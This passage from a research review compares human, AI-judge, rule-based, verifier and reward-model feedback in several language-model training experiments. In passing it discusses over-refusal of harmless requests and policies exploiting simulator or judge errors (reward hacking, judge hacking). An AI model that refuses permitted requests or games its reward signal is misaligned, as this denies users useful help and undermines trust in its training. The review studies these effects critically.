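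| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies: share rated harmless | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

Compared directly with the policy trained on human labels, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of comparisons on summarization and 52% on helpfulness (47% and 50% after adjusting for length). Both policies wrote summaries about a quarter longer than the SFT model's, and adjusting for length removes more than half of their apparent improvement over that model on summarization.

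The ties are weaker evidence of equality than they look. Lee and colleagues report that the win rates don't differ significantly from 50%, but they set no equivalence margin. Their human evaluations covered about 2,000 prompts in total. If one comparison used 600 of those, its 95% interval would be roughly ±4 points, wide enough to include a difference that a developer would care about.

The 12-point lead on harmlessness is statistically significant, but evaluators rated only whether each reply was harmless. A policy that refused more requests would score higher even if its replies were less useful.

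Four differences between the arms remain: the judge was much larger than the policy, its labels were probabilities, its prompts were chosen using human labels, and the reward models for summarization had different starting points. Choosing the prompts took 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled examples per task. At the paper's estimate of $0.67 per human label, the summarization examples would cost $2,000 to $2,700. Labeling all 92,000 pairs with AI would cost about $5,500 at an estimated $0.06 each, so the human labels used to choose the prompt would add a third to a half to the cost of AI labeling.

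The reward models' different starting points matter little. On summarization, the reward model trained on AI labels started from the SFT model, and the one trained on human labels started from plain PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The researchers tried both starting points for each reward model and kept whichever predicted held-out human choices better. The choice changed accuracy by only 0.6 points for the human-label model and 1.2 for the AI-label model.

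The choice of checkpoint is a bigger concern. For each policy, the researchers picked four high-reward checkpoints, had a language model compare their responses with the SFT model's, and read about a dozen outputs themselves. They used the same procedure for both arms, but the language model's judgments may favor the arm labeled by another language model.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies on the Stanford Human Preferences data, one with the original Reddit votes and one with AI labels. After the length adjustment, neither policy improved meaningfully on the SFT model. Banerjee and colleagues used data from the same source in their equal-dollar comparison and attributed the poor results from that data to the votes. But the AI labels also failed in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that the posts and comments themselves may be part of the problem.

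### What a smaller labeler changed

Lee and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with a labeler the same size as the policy to see how much the labeler's size mattered. They also measured how often each labeler agreed with people, and how often it picked the same position after they swapped the two summaries.

| Labeler | Agreement with human labels | Same position picked twice | Policy's win rate over SFT | Adjusted for length |
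|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | – | – |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | 68% | 59% |

The smallest labeler chose responses by their position more than half the time, yet the policy trained with it did nearly as well as the large judge's. The 3-point difference isn't significant (p = 0.07), and it disappears after adjusting for length. On this evidence, the large judge's extra ability explains little of why it tied with human labelers.

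Another experiment in the same paper kept the large labeler but gave it a basic prompt, which lowered its agreement with people from 78.0% to 76.1%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with the better prompt over the one trained with the basic prompt 59% of the time. So a 2-point loss of agreement seemed to do more harm than the earlier 15-point loss. Agreement with crowdworkers may be a poor measure of a labeler, but differences between training runs or evaluation sessions could also produce this pattern. The same labeler and prompt beat the SFT model 71% of the time in the main comparison and 67% of the time in this one. That 4-point difference, with nothing deliberately changed, is larger than the gap between human and AI labels on either summaries or helpfulness.

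Whether the AI judge's feedback reached the policy directly or through a reward model mattered at least as much as whether the labeler was a human or an AI. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small scored summaries directly during RL training, the policy's win rate over the SFT model was 74%, compared with 68% when a reward model was trained on its labels. The directly trained policy also beat the reward-model version 60% of the time. Part of that gain may come from the form of the judgment, since the direct judge rated single summaries and the labeler compared pairs. Human feedback was used only through a reward model, so comparing its 73% win rate with the direct judge's 74% confounds the source of the feedback with how it reached the policy.

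### Rules against a judge

Lyu and Rahmani did much better on repeated runs. They compared two ways of labeling safety data, both using Llama 3.3 70B. In one arm, the model answered fixed questions about each request and response, such as whether the request is for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules then turned the answers into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking decided which response was better. When a user asks about the history of chemical weapons but not for a method, the rules rank an informative answer above a refusal. In the other arm, the same model picked one of the five verdicts directly, as an ordinary judge would.

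The two labelers disagreed on 93 of 443 shared pairs. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B by DPO on each set of labels, with the same five seeds, and counted refusals on 1,319 harmless requests that look dangerous and 655 toxic requests. They also trained on labels from an earlier version of the rules, for which the model had written a new description of the request for each response.

| Labels on the 443 pairs | Refusals of benign requests | Refusals of toxic requests |
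|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Judge's verdicts | 45.58% | 84.76% |
| Rules, request described with each response | 44.61% | 85.07% |
| Rules, request described once | 40.47% | 85.01% |

The final rules led to 5.11 points fewer benign refusals than the judge (95% interval 4.69 to 5.53), with no detectable difference on toxic requests. But the earlier version of the rules beat the judge by only 0.97 points. The other 4.14 points appeared when the model described each request once, in a separate call, and the rules applied that description to both responses. Under the earlier version, the model had described the same request in two different ways in 291 of the 481 initial pairs. Most of the apparent advantage of rules over a judge may therefore come from reading the request consistently, which a judge could also do. An arm in which the judge decides what the request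 asks for before ranking the responses would test this.

The choice of pairs is the main weakness. Lyu and Rahmani drew the 481 pairs from those the earlier rules could decide, then dropped 16 that the final rules could not decide and 22 that the judge labeled as ties. They never trained a policy on pairs chosen by the judge. In most of the remaining pairs, the preferred response is a helpful answer and the other is an unjustified refusal, so the pairs mainly test whether a labeler recognizes harmless requests. The two arms might differ in other ways on a set with more dangerous requests.

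The labelers also had different instructions. The judge received a one-sentence description of each rule but not the definitions behind the questions. Its mistakes could partly be due to the missing definitions, even though the underlying model was the same.

For the final test, a program searched the first 400 characters of each response for typical refusal phrases. The program was independent of both labelers, which is a strength, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful. Fewer refusals of benign requests are an improvement only if the new answers are useful.

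Scores varied by only about 0.4 points between seeds, so five runs were more than enough for an effect of this size. The reported interval covers only that variation and treats the test requests as fixed. When Lyu and Rahmani treated the requests as a sample too, two smaller differences in the study were no longer distinguishable from zero. They describe the judge comparison as exploratory because they designed it after seeing their main results.

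### Game outcomes against a model's opinion

Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, compared labels in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game where players build empires over many turns and the right answer eventually becomes visible. The current score can mislead, because a player who invests early may trail at first but win later. Of the pairs of positions that the researchers could rank with confidence, 26% were what they call traps, where the position with the higher current score led to the worse result.

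One study trained two copies of a 7B judge on the same 3,592 pairs of game positions to predict which position in each pair would end better. For one copy, the labels came from the actual result of the game or from replaying each position to the end eight times with the game's built-in players. For the other, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the position. The judge trained on game outcomes was right on 61.0% of held-out traps, and the one trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's choices was right on 39.1%. On other pairs, they scored 85.9% and 76.3%.

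Game outcomes also supplied the correct answers for this test, so it used the same kind of label as the winning arm. The question is which position leads to a higher final score, and playing on from each position is a reasonable way to find out. The shared label would make the test uninformative if the question were one of taste. The result still depends on who plays on, because a position that suits the built-in players may not suit a stronger agent.

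The choice of pairs also favored the replay labels, because the researchers kept only pairs whose outcomes differed by more than twice their estimated error, which excluded close calls. They showed GPT-5.6 Sol each pair in only one order, although they queried their own judges in both orders to reduce position bias.

Random mistakes in the labels can't explain the size of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's labels matched the outcomes on 67.8% of the training pairs. If its errors had been random, they would have made the second judge less certain and pulled that judge's accuracy toward 50%. Instead, the second judge's accuracy on traps fell well below 50%, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the visible score. The test also magnifies the gap because half of its pairs are traps. At the natural rate of 26%, the two judges would be right about 79% and 67% of the time.

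This experiment trained each judge with one seed and never trained a policy on the model's labels. It measures whether an AI judge inherits its labeler's blind spot, but not how much that blind spot would harm a player.

The same paper does train policies in another experiment. An 8B agent learned to play from the end-of-game score, from the current score, or from a judge trained on replays. Training began near the end of the game and moved to earlier starting points in four phases, and the better reward depends on which result one reads:

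| Reward | Gain, phase with 80 turns left | Gain, full-game phase | Final score, full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-game score | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Current score | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| End-of-game score early, judge later | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |
| Current score early, judge later | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the judge arm's gain of 8.94 points, which is 77% above the best alternative. But each arm entered that phase from its own earlier checkpoint. In the previous phase, the judge arm had gained only 3.61 points, against 7.11 for the end-of-game arm, which may have left it more room to improve. The judge arm still finished training with the lowest score of the five arms. Three seeds are also too few to estimate its lead in that phase precisely. It beat the end-of-game arm by 0.7, 6.9 and 4.2 points, which gives a 95% interval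 of about −4 to +12 for the mean difference.

The judge arm's reward also included the end-of-game score, so the experiment compares a program's score alone with the same score plus a judge's feedback during the game.

### Reward models, verifiers and judges in one experiment

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues come closest to a three-way comparison in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and scored the outputs during training with a reward model, a verifier or an AI judge. They call the reward-model arms RLHF. Each arm used 3,000 problems from one collection, either "hard to verify" or "easy to verify". The main measure was the average score on five mathematics competitions, which was 35.2 before training.

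| Scorer | Size | Hard, no reference answer | Hard, with reference | Easy, no reference | Easy, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene reward model | 8B | 29.8 | – | – | – |
| Skywork reward model | 8B | 36.0 | – | 37.3 | – |
| AceMath reward model | 7B | 36.1 | – | – | – |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | – | – | 35.7 | – | 39.6 |
| General-verifier, a small trained model | 1.5B | – | 37.7 | – | – |
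| Llama 3.1 judge | 8B | 35.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 judge | 1.7B | 38.8 | 40.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3 judge | 32B | 41.9 | 41.2 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS judge | 120B | 41.3 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 judge with extra training | 32B | 43.4 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 40.9 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that AI judges outperform human feedback and verifiers. The table supports this for the scorers they used, but it is much weaker evidence about the three reward sources in general.

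The study used three existing reward models trained on other data, one of which, AceMath, specializes in mathematics. No one labeled responses for the study. The 7-point gap between the best reward model and the best judge therefore mixes the effect of label source with the effects of label age, subject and scorer type.

The best judge was also four times the size of the reward models. Aggarwal and colleagues collected responses from the policy, had GPT-OSS-120B mark them right or wrong, and trained the judge on 18,774 of these examples. None of the reward models had been trained on the policy's own mistakes. When the judge was trained on another model's responses instead, the policy scored 41.1 or 40.4, below the 41.9 it scored with a judge that had no extra training. Training a reward model on the same 18,774 examples would have made the comparison between judges and reward models much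 fairer.

The judge's advantage over the reward model disappears when both have 8B parameters. The policy trained with the 8B Llama judge scored 35.7, against 36.0 for the one trained with the 8B Skywork reward model. The policy trained with the 1.7B Qwen3 judge scored higher than both, so size alone doesn't explain the results, and the judge's reasoning ability seems to matter more.

The verifier did poorly because of how the hard-to-verify problems were chosen. The researchers put a problem in that group if a rule-based program such as Math-Verify couldn't reliably check its answer, then used Math-Verify as the reward on those same problems. The best judge with reference answers beat it by 7.6 points on that group and by 1.2 points on the easy problems. The larger lead shows how much a judge helps where rules fail, so the smaller one is closer to the effect of the reward source itself.

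The experiment varies access to the answers separately from the scorer, as a clean design should. Reference answers raised the policy's result by 1.9 points with the 1.7B judge. They also made the untrained 32B judge's verdicts 16 points more accurate but, surprisingly, the greater accuracy again didn't produce a better policy, as results with the 32B judges didn't change.

Small differences in the table aren't reliable. The mathematics results have no error estimates, and each competition has only about 30 problems. Each score should be an average of 16 attempts, but some HMMT 2024 scores may come from a single attempt, because several are 23.3, 26.7, 30.0 or 33.3, exactly what 7, 8, 9 or 10 correct answers out of 30 would give. Without HMMT 2024, the trained 32B judge's lead over the untrained one falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, but both still lead the reward models.

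The study had no placebo arm, which matters because random rewards have improved some earlier Qwen models. Aggarwal and colleagues report similar conclusions for a Llama-based policy, so a quirk of the Qwen family is unlikely to explain the whole result. Several arms on the same policy also had weak scores, which suggests that training on an arbitrary reward wasn't enough.

For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real users and gave the judge a different job. A 1.7B judge compared every pair among eight responses, in both orders, which takes 56 judgments per prompt. A reward model scores each response once. The policies then faced two AI evaluators, GPT-4o on AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard:

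| Scorer | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene reward model | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Judge, comparing pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Judge, scoring one response at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |

The pairwise judge leads on two of the three tests. When it scores responses singly, as the reward models do, it falls behind Skywork on both. Much of its advantage on chat therefore comes from comparing responses in pairs and making more judgments. A developer may find the extra comparisons worthwhile, but the measured advantage includes their effect. The evaluators were also language models, so this test can't show whether people would prefer the judge-trained policy.

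An earlier experiment in the same paper isolates the scorer better. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each of two problem sets with three scorers, all of which had the reference answers. One set mostly had numerical answers. The other required objects such as matrices, sets and equations, which can be written correctly in many notations. The researchers chose checkpoints using separate validation questions. The figures are averages over the final benchmarks, on which the model scored 13.3 before training.

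| Scorer | Mostly numerical answers | Mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

Replacing the program with a large AI judge gained less than 2 points when policies were trained on numerical answers and more than 15 when they were trained on mathematical objects. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded part of the final test, but the gap also appears on AIME 2024, whose numerical answers leave a grader little discretion. The three policies trained on mathematical objects scored 5.5, 0.4 and 22.7 on AIME 2024.

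The middle row shows that a verifier can do better on a fixed test of accuracy and still produce a worse policy. On 168 answers where Math-Verify and o3 had disagreed, general-verifier matched human verdicts 83% of the time and Math-Verify only 6%. Yet on mathematical objects, general-verifier produced a worse policy than Math-Verify did, and that policy scored below its starting point.

### Live rewards from people, a judge and a verifier

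A brief search of arXiv found no study that trains copies of one policy on live rewards from all three sources. Such a study may exist, but if none does, cost alone would explain why. A full-length run in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment scores 256 responses at each of 1,000 steps. At $0.67 per judgment, human scoring would cost about $170,000 per run.

Simulating people would make a live "human" arm affordable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains 9B policies on choices from a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator draws each choice at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picks the response it rates lower, as a person might. But a policy trained this way would learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which may not be the errors people make.

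*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) tightly controls a live comparison between its own method and a judge baseline. Both use the same starting model, data, number of outputs, optimization settings and drift penalty. The judge and the model that checks evidence in the new method are both frozen copies of the policy's base model, Qwen3.5-9B, so a stronger scorer cannot explain any difference in results. Neither has the correct answers during training. Adding a verifier with the answer key and a group of people to this setup would produce most of the missing study.

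### The studies side by side

The table shows how well these studies, and five from earlier sections, meet the main requirements for comparing reward sources. The five are Banerjee and colleagues' equal-dollar comparison, Ivison and colleagues' 14 preference datasets, Sharma and colleagues' test of AI feedback against imitation, the Meta and Yale study of reasoning judges (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*), and Wang's experiment on judge hacking. "Same" means the arms shared the item.

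| Study | Sources compared | Prompts and responses | Labels or scores | Ability and information | Route to the policy | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People, judge | Same | Same number, different form | Judge larger than policy, smaller one tried on one task | Nearly the same | Separate human evaluators |
| Lyu and Rahmani | Rules, judge | Same, chosen by the rules | Same number and form | Same model, different instructions | Same | Refusal detector |
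| Liu and colleagues, Freeciv labels | Game outcomes, AI model | Same, chosen by outcomes | Same number and form | Outcomes reveal the future | No policy trained | Game outcomes |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, competition mathematics | Reward models, verifiers, judges | Same prompts within each column | Live scores | Unmatched sizes, reference answers varied | Live scoring throughout | Competition answers |
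| Banerjee and colleagues | People, judge | Different | Same cost | Unmatched | Same | AI judge |
| Ivison and colleagues | People, judges, answer checks | Different | Different numbers | Unmatched | Same | Same 11 benchmarks |
| Sharma and colleagues | Imitation, judge | Same prompts | No human labels | Teacher's strength varied | Different by design | The training judge |
| Meta and Yale | Several judges | Same prompts | Live scores | Varied by design | Same | Judge that taught the others |
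| Wang | Judges, verifier | Same prompts | Live scores | Only the verifier has the answers | Same | Answer key |
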